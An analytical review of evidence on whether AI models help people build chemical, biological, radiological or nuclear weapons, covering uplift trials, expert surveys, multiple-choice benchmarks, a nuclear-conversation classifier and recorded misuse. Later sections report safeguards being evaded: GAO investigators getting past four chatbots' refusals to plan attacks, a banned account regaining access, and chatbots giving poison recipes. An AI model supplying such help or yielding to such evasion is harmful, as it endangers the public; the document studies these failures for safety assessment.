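The specialists also disagreed widely about how dangerous the plans were. On average, scientists gave a plan written with AI a 7% chance of succeeding in releasing the agent, while experts on terrorism and security gave it 25%. For causing about 100 casualties, the averages were 2.6% and nearly 20%. Nobody can test the plans by carrying them out, so the results of planning trials will always depend heavily on who marks them.

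### The trials side by side

Two small laboratory pilots in 2025 preceded Active Site's trial. Anthropic tested eight people and found no evidence of uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues tested ten, five with AI and five without, and saw a slight trend in favour of AI. The table compares both pilots with the other controlled trials.

| Trial | People | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning an attack | No significant difference |
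| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Planning an attack | At most a mild benefit, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 in each group | Planning an attack | Scores 1.70 or 2.53 times as high, depending on the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 novices | Planning an attack | No material uplift |
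| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | Slight trend in favour of AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI |

AI has helped novices most with questions that have definite answers. Its effect on attack plans varies from trial to trial, and in the laboratory no trial has shown a clear effect on completing a whole sequence of tasks. The figures shouldn't be ranked, because they measure different things. The 4.16 in the desk study is an odds ratio, Anthropic's 2.53 is a ratio of scores, and the 1.4 in the laboratory trial is a ratio of success rates. The trials also used different models and gave participants anywhere from a few hours to eight weeks.

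### Newer models

All of these laboratory results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and no completed laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026. The evidence on newer models is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better.

In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials for the DNA task. If newer models had led all of them to the right materials and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group compared with 18% of the internet group. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people whom the models misled may also have been worse at the practical work. A better result on one task would also not remove the difficulty of the next.

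The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus but did no laboratory work. They used either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The trial therefore tested only what Beam's release would add, not how much either model helps beyond what novices can find on the internet. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

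Slow trials are a problem when models change quickly. Developers released four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running. According to METR, companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of a model's training to its release, which is too short for a trial of this kind. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR describes skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests in between.

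This would work best for models that stay on a company's own computers, because the company could strengthen their safeguards if a later trial found a danger. It would work less well for open-weight models.

### Novices or experts?

Some biosecurity writers think the trials are testing the wrong people. Experts can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. If so, by the time a trial shows that novices can succeed, trained people may have had dangerous help for years. Aum's biological programme and the anthrax letters are also reasons to study trained people.

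Gupta and colleagues deliberately left out experts. They argue that skilled people can already plan an attack without AI, and that companies' safety policies mostly concern whether a model gives dangerous abilities to people who lacked them. Another reason to study novices is that people without biology doctorates account for most of the added attacks in Righetti's model.

But leaving experts out makes sense only if they are already capable. Someone trained in one branch of biology may be stuck on a step that belongs to another, and help with that step could be enough for them to succeed. Righetti himself assumes that most biologists with doctorates could not yet make a known virus.

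The most important group may be people between complete beginners and experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, for the same reasons that experts might. The laboratory trial found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI when growing cells. But nearly all its participants had very little experience, so it could hardly have detected such a difference.

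Desk trials give some support to the idea that AI helps experts. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts with AI scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, though neither difference was statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported a 33-person trial that tested how well biologists with doctorates could plan a biological catastrophe. Those with access to its models averaged 0.64 out of 1, significantly higher than the 0.37 averaged by those with only the internet. Even so, none of the plans seemed fully workable to the judges.

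None of the laboratory trials in the table tested experts. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gives an indirect clue about how they would do with AI. In this test, the company Gamow Labs measured whether AI can choose the next experiment in a real project. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria, which the company based on the scientists' actual decisions. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert might be able to supply such a hint, but a novice would not know that one was needed. The test had only 20 tasks and no human users, so any conclusion about experts remains a guess.

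Experts are harder to study because they differ so much. It wouldn't be fair to compare a researcher two years past a doctorate with a professor who has twenty years in virology. One solution is to give each expert one task with AI and a similar task without it, then compare the two results. Half would start with AI and half without, so that practice on the first task didn't favour either condition. The two tasks would have to be equally difficult, and the trial would need enough specialists willing to spend weeks on them. Success is also harder to define for experts than for novices. Active Site could check its participants' samples against known standards, but a team designing something new would have no established standard to check against.

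## Evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is less public evidence about AI and chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons than about AI and biology. Nuclear weapon designs are secret, an international treaty bans the production of chemical weapons, and volunteers cannot safely practise with nerve agents or strong radioactive sources. No trial comparable to Active Site's laboratory work with a harmless virus seems to exist for any of the three.

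Researchers have instead asked specialists for their opinions, graded written attack plans and given AI models multiple-choice tests. Gupta and colleagues list only one earlier study that covered a mixture of CBRN weapons, a 30-person trial that Anthropic ran in 2024. It found no significant uplift. Governments may have done more testing than they publish, so the lack of public evidence isn't a sign that AI gives attackers no help.

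### What weapons specialists expect

Bajema and Zarka published the broadest assessment in September 2025. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction for the US Department of Defense, funded it. Bajema and Zarka began with published research and interviews, then sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions. Each specialist answered the parts in their own field. At a workshop, people from government, universities and industry discussed the answers and worked out how things might develop over the next five to ten years.

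Between 20 and 42 people answered each main nuclear question, and between 17 and 34 answered each main chemical one. Most came from the United States and allied countries, and many advise governments. Such people know a lot about the obstacles to building weapons but may not know how fast AI is improving. Bajema and Zarka warn that their conclusions could soon be out of date. Because of its job, the sponsor has little reason to play down the danger.

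The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps people who already have skill and money more than people who have neither.

Most respondents thought AI could help with simulations and three-dimensional models of nuclear weapons if it had good data. But the basic science is already public, the crucial design details are secret, and advanced nuclear states have already refined their designs. The governments most likely to benefit are therefore those that are new to nuclear weapons and have some secret data of their own. Respondents expected only modest help with manufacturing, mostly for the non-nuclear parts.

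They expected more from AI in chemistry. There was strong agreement that it can predict how toxic a molecule will be and help design new ones. Bajema and Zarka think it would most help people who already have some training in chemistry, though they would still need practical skill, large quantities of ingredients and a way to avoid poisoning themselves. Established chemical weapons also work well enough that most attackers have little reason to look for new ones. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI may slightly lower the barrier for newcomers.

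For all three types of weapon, the respondents considered disinformation and help with planning an operation the most immediate dangers, though neither has much to do with making weapons. False reports during a chemical attack could send ambulances to the wrong place or start a panic, and a hoax could do some of the same damage without any chemical. Trials that grade the quality of a weapons plan don't measure this danger.

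### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Bajema and Zarka describe getting and processing it as the fundamental barrier, because the work takes enormous resources, large facilities and rare expertise. AI can't produce the material or replace experience in assembling a complex device.

One barrier can matter so much because the chances of completing each stage multiply, as described earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that a terrorist group has a one-in-10,000 chance of obtaining enough fissile material. Even if AI gave the group perfect help with every other stage, its overall chance of building and using a bomb would be no better than one in 10,000. Osama bin Laden had a scientist's sketch of a bomb, which a chatbot would have improved, but he almost certainly had no fissile material.

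A terrorist group could hardly make fissile material, so it would have to steal or buy it. Gupta and colleagues cite a University of Maryland database of nuclear material that has escaped official control. It records 23 known thefts or insider transfers of the most dangerous kinds of material, which the authorities recovered in 19 cases. The other four cases don't mean that four groups now have enough for a bomb. But the database can't include thefts that nobody noticed, so the true share of successful thefts could be higher. If AI does affect nuclear terrorism, it would have to do so through theft and smuggling.

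Unlike non-state actors, some governments can make the material themselves. Bajema and Zarka think AI could help them do this more efficiently and perhaps at a smaller, less visible site. They are also concerned about AI in the command systems of states that already have nuclear weapons, where the danger is that people rely on AI too much, not that it helps them build weapons.

### A list of toxic molecules

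The best-known demonstration of what AI can do in chemistry came from a small American drug-discovery company. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an experiment with software that normally helps chemists avoid toxic molecules. When the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead, it proposed 40,000 in less than six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, which suggests the results were plausible, and others were new. The researchers didn't make any of them.

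The usual reply is that making a weapon from the list would be difficult. The toxicity of the new molecules was only predicted, and a molecule designed on a computer may be unstable or impossible to make. Anyone who wanted to use the list would have to choose a molecule, produce it in quantity, survive the process and find a way to deliver it. Bajema and Zarka's respondents agreed that newer software can design molecules and is improving rapidly, but said that turning a molecule into a weapon still requires expert chemists and suitable facilities.

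The experiment also provides little evidence about what novices could do, because professionals carried it out with specialised software they already knew how to use. Even experts may not need a longer list of poisons. Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, used a nerve agent that chemists had known about for decades, and experts thought that a different method of release could have killed thousands. A new molecule would mainly help someone who wanted to avoid controls on familiar ones, and that is more likely to be a government or a highly skilled group than a lone attacker.

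### Novices' plans

Gupta and colleagues ran the only large published trial that compares all four types of weapon. The previous section covered its biological results. The trial had 527 participants, and 67 specialists marked their plans. As in the biology part, some participants used the AI from the start, some used it only to revise a plan, and some did not use it at all.

In the chemical and radiological parts, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people at a public event. In the nuclear part, they played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire the fissile material for one weapon and take it across a border. Nobody planned how to build a bomb, so the nuclear result concerns only smuggling.

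| | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear (smuggling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 137 | 120 | 135 |
| Material uplift | No | Yes | No |
| AI's instruction rated expert-level or better | 69% | 68% | 26% |
| Specialists' average estimate that an AI-assisted plan would succeed | 11% | 23% | 8% |
| Share of known past attempts that succeeded | 55% | 7% | 17% |

With the 139 biology participants, the group sizes add up to 531, slightly more than the stated total. For chemical and radiological weapons, "succeed" means releasing the harmful agent, whether or not it injures many people, and for the nuclear part it means delivering the material. The estimates come from the panel that was more pessimistic about the plan, either the technical specialists or the operational ones.

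Only the radiological part showed material uplift, under the same strict definition as in biology. The clearest improvement was in the science and engineering of plans that people wrote with AI from the start. Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological result as "slightly above" their threshold and the overall result as below it. They don't know why only this field showed uplift, and they list finding out as a high priority. One possible reason is that a radiological plan had fewer steps than a chemical or biological one, so a novice with good advice had fewer chances to make a mistake.

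This finding is evidence for the uplift view, but it concerns a kind of weapon that has never killed on a large scale. Gupta and colleagues used a database of 42 past radiological plots. The attackers released something in only three, and the worst of these caused 50 casualties. Contamination could still be frightening and very expensive to clean up. Someone who worries mainly about millions of deaths, as Amodei does, will learn less from this result than from the biology trials.

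In chemistry, the model improved the operational side of plans that people revised, such as avoiding the police, but not by enough to count as material uplift. It did not improve the science. Survey respondents had likewise expected AI to help with planning an operation sooner than with making a weapon. However, people who revised their plans had four extra hours on a second day as well as the AI, and no group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

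Specialists rated the AI's chemical instruction as expert-level in more than two-thirds of cases, yet it produced no material uplift in chemistry. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without making its students' plans much better than those of people with a search engine. This matters for safety policies such as Amazon's, which combine the quality of a model's instruction with the uplift it gives. A test of instruction alone would have given almost the same result for chemical and radiological weapons.

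After the trial, the developers trained the model further and changed the filters on its output. When they repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The safeguards evidently worked against novices in a controlled exercise, but the retest doesn't show what the model could do for someone who removed them.

### A second report from Amazon

Amazon had described the same pattern in January in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), which reports a study with nearly 800 participants. AI improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans, while the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons stayed below Amazon's threshold. The company added filters and monitoring for radiological topics and released the model.

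This is not independent confirmation, because the same outside firm, Nemesys Insights, worked on both studies and several Amazon researchers signed both reports. The two may also describe some of the same work. Krishna and colleagues give no figure for the radiological improvement. A trial by another company or a government would add much more to the evidence.

### What a mark on paper can show

A planning trial can show whether AI helps people notice missing steps and correct mistakes that a specialist would recognise. The specialists in Gupta's trial didn't know who had used AI, so their marks are fairly good evidence that one group's plans were better than another's, though they are poor evidence that any plan would work.

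Technical specialists gave the AI-assisted chemical plans an average 11% chance of releasing the agent and the same chance of causing at least 100 casualties. They apparently thought that a release would almost always cause mass casualties. But of 214 known plots in which attackers used a chemical agent, only 11, or about 5%, caused 100 or more casualties. The comparison is rough because many of those attackers probably weren't trying to hurt so many people, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the specialists' estimates shouldn't be put directly into a risk model such as Righetti's.

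Specialists also couldn't observe many things that decide whether an attack succeeds. A participant who writes that he will buy equipment hasn't had to find a seller, answer the seller's questions, make the equipment work or keep going for months. The people who marked the plans treated each stage as if every earlier stage had gone well. This is a sensible way to compare stages, but it hides how one small mistake can ruin the next step.

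Time limits could make AI look more useful than it is. Participants had six hours to write their first plan, while an attacker might have weeks. In that time, someone with only the internet might find most of what the AI supplied on the first day, so the trial may have measured time saved as much as new ability. But an attacker with AI would also have weeks, and could ask it for help each time something went wrong. Amodei fears this continuing help most, and a one-day exercise can't test it.

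The comparison with past attempts also needs care. Gupta and colleagues treated a plan as reliable if specialists thought it was at least as likely to succeed as past attempts had been. Few radiological plots had led to a release, so a radiological plan needed only an estimated 7% chance of success to pass, while a chemical plan needed 55%. The radiological plans passed with 23%, well below the chemical threshold. This part of the assessment also didn't compare the plans with ones written without AI, so evidence of uplift has to come from the separate comparison between groups.

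### Multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests are cheaper than trials with people but resemble a real attack even less. The most common one for chemistry, part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, has 408 questions with four possible answers each, on subjects that include making, buying and purifying chemicals. It leaves out information that its creators considered too sensitive to publish, so it covers topics related to the most dangerous knowledge but not that knowledge itself.

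The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses this test as its main public evidence on chemical weapons. Reflection's open-weight model, Beam, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly. All the open-weight models in the comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, and random guessing would score 25%. If the models guessed at random whenever they lacked the answer, Beam got about half of the questions right without guessing, and the best model about 71%.

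Reflection concluded that releasing Beam would add little to the chemical danger, because other open-weight models contain at least as much relevant knowledge. The scores support that narrow claim, but they don't show that the existing models are harmless. If every developer compares a new model only with its competitors, all models could become more dangerous without any single release seeming to matter. Detecting that would require a comparison with the internet alone.

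The scores may also underestimate what a model can do. Reflection recorded the answer letter to which Beam assigned the highest probability, out of four, without letting it reason first. Amazon reported 71% for Nova 2.0 Lite on the same test, but that was the best result from several levels of reasoning, so the two scores don't show which model has more chemistry knowledge.

A low score is easier to interpret than a high one, provided the test drew out the model's full ability. A model that lacks basic knowledge of a subject can't teach it reliably. A high score doesn't show whether the model would answer a harmful question, whether its advice would stay coherent over many steps, or whether a novice could follow it. The chemical plans in Gupta's trial are a reason not to assume that knowledgeable answers make a user capable.

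These tests also leave out whole categories of weapon. Reflection's only trial with people covered biology, and its safety framework has no category for radiological or nuclear weapons. Amazon's six automated tests of CBRN knowledge covered only biology and chemistry. Amazon found the radiological uplift because it also tested people, and a developer that relied on the automated tests would have missed it.

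### The nuclear classifier

The most direct public dispute about AI and nuclear weapons is over a filter for Claude. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. They began working together in 2024. At the time, a private company had no good way to judge whether a model was revealing nuclear secrets, because the company wasn't allowed to know them.

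NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list so that people without access to nuclear secrets could use it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which sorts conversations roughly as a spam filter sorts email.

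The NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could show the other its real material to test the classifier. Anthropic instead wrote artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

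The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. It missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts, which is a more serious mistake in a weapons filter than a false alarm. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first described that 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, but Axios later corrected the article.

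These figures are less informative than they seem. All three can be true only if about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas Anthropic says that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare. The test used slightly more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of those 80.

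Even a small rate of false alarms matters when real threats are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the harmful conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A person or another program would have to sort through the alarms.

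When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it flagged conversations in which people discussed nuclear weapons because of events in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as being about the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic testers who were sending Claude harmful questions and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a better test than the artificial prompts, but nobody can count the dangerous conversations the classifier missed in real use.

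Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater", according to the AI Now Institute's short summary of her argument. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is irrelevant. This argument goes further than her 2024 paper did.

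When Anthropic announced the classifier, it justified the project partly by saying that models are becoming more capable and that developers need to watch whether those models can provide dangerous technical knowledge. This would justify building a filter before it is needed, but it doesn't show that Claude can already provide knowledge that the filter needs to block.

Khlaaf's argument is stronger for the design details that governments keep secret than for public information, which Bajema and Zarka say AI can easily search and which could help someone who doesn't know where to start. A model might also work out something useful that isn't in its training data. The NNSA's testers are among the few people who could find out whether Claude can do either well enough to matter, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't say what they found. The agency may have decided to help with a filter because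 the tests worried it, or only because a filter seemed an easy precaution.

A filter that blocks nothing important could still do harm if customers or officials took it as proof that a model was safe. A group without fissile material can't build a nuclear bomb whatever advice Claude gives it, so a filter shouldn't be judged only by whether it stops terrorists from building one. A government that has the material but few experienced designers would have more use for such advice, and more ways to get it.

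## What developers have concluded and what misuse has been recorded

Anthropic's nuclear filter is one of several precautions that AI companies have taken without publishing proof that they were necessary. Companies have usually added safeguards when their tests could no longer show that a model was safe, which can happen well before any test shows that it is dangerous. Records of misuse are hard to interpret because it is often unclear why people ask chatbots about weapons or whether the answers make them more capable.

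### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, including classifiers that block a narrow range of material about CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the decision as precautionary. The company could no longer "confidently rule out" that its best model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons.

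Its reasons included the planning trial described earlier and a virology test on which Claude went from scoring below specialists to scoring above them within a year. Anthropic's eight-person laboratory pilot had found no uplift, but the participants with only the internet did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle than many people think. The company considers AI-assisted biological attacks a low-probability, high-impact danger, and says its own staff disagree about how large the risk is.

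OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks online, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines that level as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it added the safeguards anyway. The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

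Suppose a company counts a model as dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success. A trial gives a range of plausible effects, and the company's conclusion depends on where that range falls relative to a doubling.

| Plausible effect on the chance of success | Rules out a doubling? | Shows a doubling? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.3 times | Yes | No |
| 0.74 to 2.62 times | No | No |
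| 2.2 to 4 times | No | Yes |

The middle row shows the range around Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task, and the other two rows are invented. A small trial will usually end up in the middle row whatever the true effect is, so "cannot rule out" may reflect a lack of evidence more than a dangerous model. The 2025 decisions were not findings that chatbots can help novices build weapons.

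There is still a good argument for acting in the middle row, because requiring safeguards until companies can rule out a danger gives them a reason to run better trials, while requiring safeguards only after someone proves a danger would give them a reason to run few trials or small ones. Amazon's radiological result is one of the few published findings that a model did exceed a company's threshold, and it concerned written plans.

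### Anthropic's two thresholds

By 2026 Anthropic was using separate thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological danger. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. The second, CB-2, concerns help for better-resourced teams with expert members, and covers novel weapons that could do far more damage.

In its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true, since a model could save a skilled team months of work without helping it make something new and much worse.

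Three months later, Anthropic sounded less sure. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests clearly showed 2025 models, including Opus 4, were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The evidence for current models is no longer certain, and Anthropic says it cannot give "that same assurance" about them. It released Fable 5 with filters that cover a much wider range of biological questions.

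Anthropic's decision of May 2025, when it said it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, was about people with basic training. The later statement is about experts, who already know much of what a chatbot could teach a beginner, so the two are consistent. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, leaves out the word "sophisticated", which makes it sound as if Anthropic had cleared its older models altogether.

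### Reasons to understate and to overstate

Developers judge their own products, and they can gain from either overstating or understating the risks. Safeguards cost money to run and irritate customers whose harmless questions they block. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI reportedly lowered the rating that autumn. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises the investigation, employees kept finding worrying answers after the model's release. Executives also reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers.

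Either commercial pressure or an honest change of mind could explain those facts. A company may lower a rating because better tests show less danger, and health researchers need answers about pathogens. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right unless they see the tests.

Developers also have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate the risk. A model that seems powerful enough to need guarding also seems worth paying for, as Quartz's remark about Amodei's "positioning statement" implies. Strict rules may also be harder for small competitors to meet. Anthropic's September report recommends checking who users are and offering advanced biology only to trusted ones. This may be good policy, but it also suits a company that already has the staff to do this.

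Safeguards can cost a company money, since a researcher whose question Claude refuses, for instance, can go to a competitor. That gives some reason to believe a company that says it needs safeguards. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test some of Anthropic's models before release, but the company takes part voluntarily.

### Scientists whose purpose is unclear

Anthropic's September report covers accounts it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026 for activity ranging from dating scams to espionage. It includes five biological cases, and Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind from its own platform. The users in those five cases were working scientists, most of them in military or state-supported research, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and does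 not claim that they intended harm.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Such work can lead to vaccines, but the applicants planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the people running the service used to send the request regained access within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the same line of research.

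The second user spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined the user to its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that these weaker models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data and study plans.

In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The other two scientists worked on venoms and toxins. One was explicitly looking for painkillers and other medicines, while the other told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in official progress reports.

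Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the virus work at the military institute "was meant to be weaponised". But Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who read the report before publication, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Nothing Anthropic has published establishes that they were. A military laboratory may study a dangerous virus to protect soldiers from it, or may use that explanation to hide a weapons programme.

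Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual. When it reviewed 30 days of use linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases involve experts who already had laboratories, so they provide little evidence about terrorists or loners. They fit the opinion of Bajema and Zarka's specialists that AI speeds up the work of people with skill and money, though by how much is unknown. A scientist who gets a grant application from Claude in an hour may save several weeks of writing, but the experiments will take as long as before unless Claude also helps with those. Anthropic says the cases aren't evidence that Claude is now bringing a biological attack closer.

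### The banned ChatGPT users

The Wall Street Journal's investigation covers people closer to those whom proponents of the uplift view worry about. According to The Decoder, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT since summer 2025 how to make biological weapons or poisons. Some received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Herald Business reports that specialists in biology and terrorism reviewed conversations for the Journal and found some of the answers lethally accurate.

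OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the police, and American law did not require it to. The company says it alerts the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. People sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

A Romanian account, *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, reports that the Journal could not establish whether the users were really trying to make weapons or testing what the chatbot would say. One user who had asked about ricin, a poison, reportedly went on to mention killing his parents, which would be a grave crime but not a mass-casualty attack.

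The answers show that the safeguards sometimes failed, but they don't show uplift, because nobody compared them with what the same users could have found through a search engine. A high-school student who can understand an answer may still be unable to carry it out in a laboratory. In Active Site's trial, AI made no clear difference in the laboratory.

The number of users can still be compared with Righetti's estimates of willingness. Before any AI advance, his central rates imply that between two and three people a year in his three groups would try to cause an epidemic, if the rates apply to everyone with enough money, regardless of skill. If 300 people a year ask a chatbot about such weapons and one in a hundred is serious, that makes three people, which is close to his figure. If one in ten is serious, his figure is about ten times too low. The comparison is rough because some users asked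 about ordinary poisons and some may have had no money for equipment. The companies have the conversations, so they could probably estimate the share who were serious better than anyone else.

OpenAI has since made more reports to the police, or at least been more open about how many it makes. It says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It gave no breakdown, so all the referrals could involve threats with guns and knives.

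### Armed groups with conventional weapons

The clearest evidence that terrorists use AI for more than propaganda comes from Nigeria. For a study published in July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in the country's north-east. They came from both main factions, one of which is affiliated with the Islamic State, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

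Juelich found that the factions had set up specialised AI units and training. ADF Magazine reports that members used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek to plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosives. They also used AI to review missions afterwards. None of this involved CBRN weapons.

According to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, one former fighter recalled that the group used AI to help analyse attacks in which forces of 200 had suffered heavy losses, and learned to send smaller, better-coordinated units. People involved in the research say AI improved tactics the group already had. This is consistent with the CSIS view that terrorists prefer established methods, although the factions adopted AI faster than many specialists expected.

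The interviews don't show how much AI helped. Former members may remember the advice that worked and forget the advice that didn't, and a commander who has just lost many men might have changed tactics without a chatbot. Nobody compared AI-assisted attacks with other attacks. Press accounts also differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The dates matter because the models of 2023 were much weaker than later ones.

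Anthropic reports a more technical case from northern Yemen, where a group used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Volz thinks the context clearly points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia, although Anthropic doesn't name them. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

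Amodei worries about this kind of continued help when work goes wrong. But the group already had engineers and hardware, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. Coaching should also help most with work that gives quick, clear results, as software does.

### A covert government test

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by posing as an attacker, without telling the companies. Investigators used two of the chatbots to plan a bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the electricity grid, but did not include a CBRN scenario. GAO completed its report on the tests, *Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2026 and released it on 18 November.

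All four chatbots' safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing requests or suspending an account, but the investigators got past all of them. Each chatbot produced usable information in less than 12 hours, which the investigators checked through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO concluded that the plans were largely viable, though it couldn't test a real attack.

GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new. It says the chatbots assembled in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months, but it did not measure the time saved. The companies objected that no control group had tried the same task with a search engine, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During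 Testing* reports, so the plans don't show what a beginner would have produced. GAO agreed that one test per chatbot was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the companies.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation, said it showed that the danger was "no longer theoretical". The test showed that safeguards fail against determined and experienced people. The filters for biological weapons might not have failed, because companies have put more work into those, as Brobst complains.

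GAO's Kevin Walsh said the products are "not fully in the control" of the companies that run them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Both sides of the debate can use this finding. Safeguards are fallible systems too, so a government that permits a dangerous model because the developer has promised to filter its answers may be trusting the filter too much.

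### Intent and weapon type

| Who used the AI | Purpose | CBRN weapons? | Difference AI made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists using Claude, five cases | Undetermined | Research with possible biological weapons uses | Limited in one case, unmeasured in the others |
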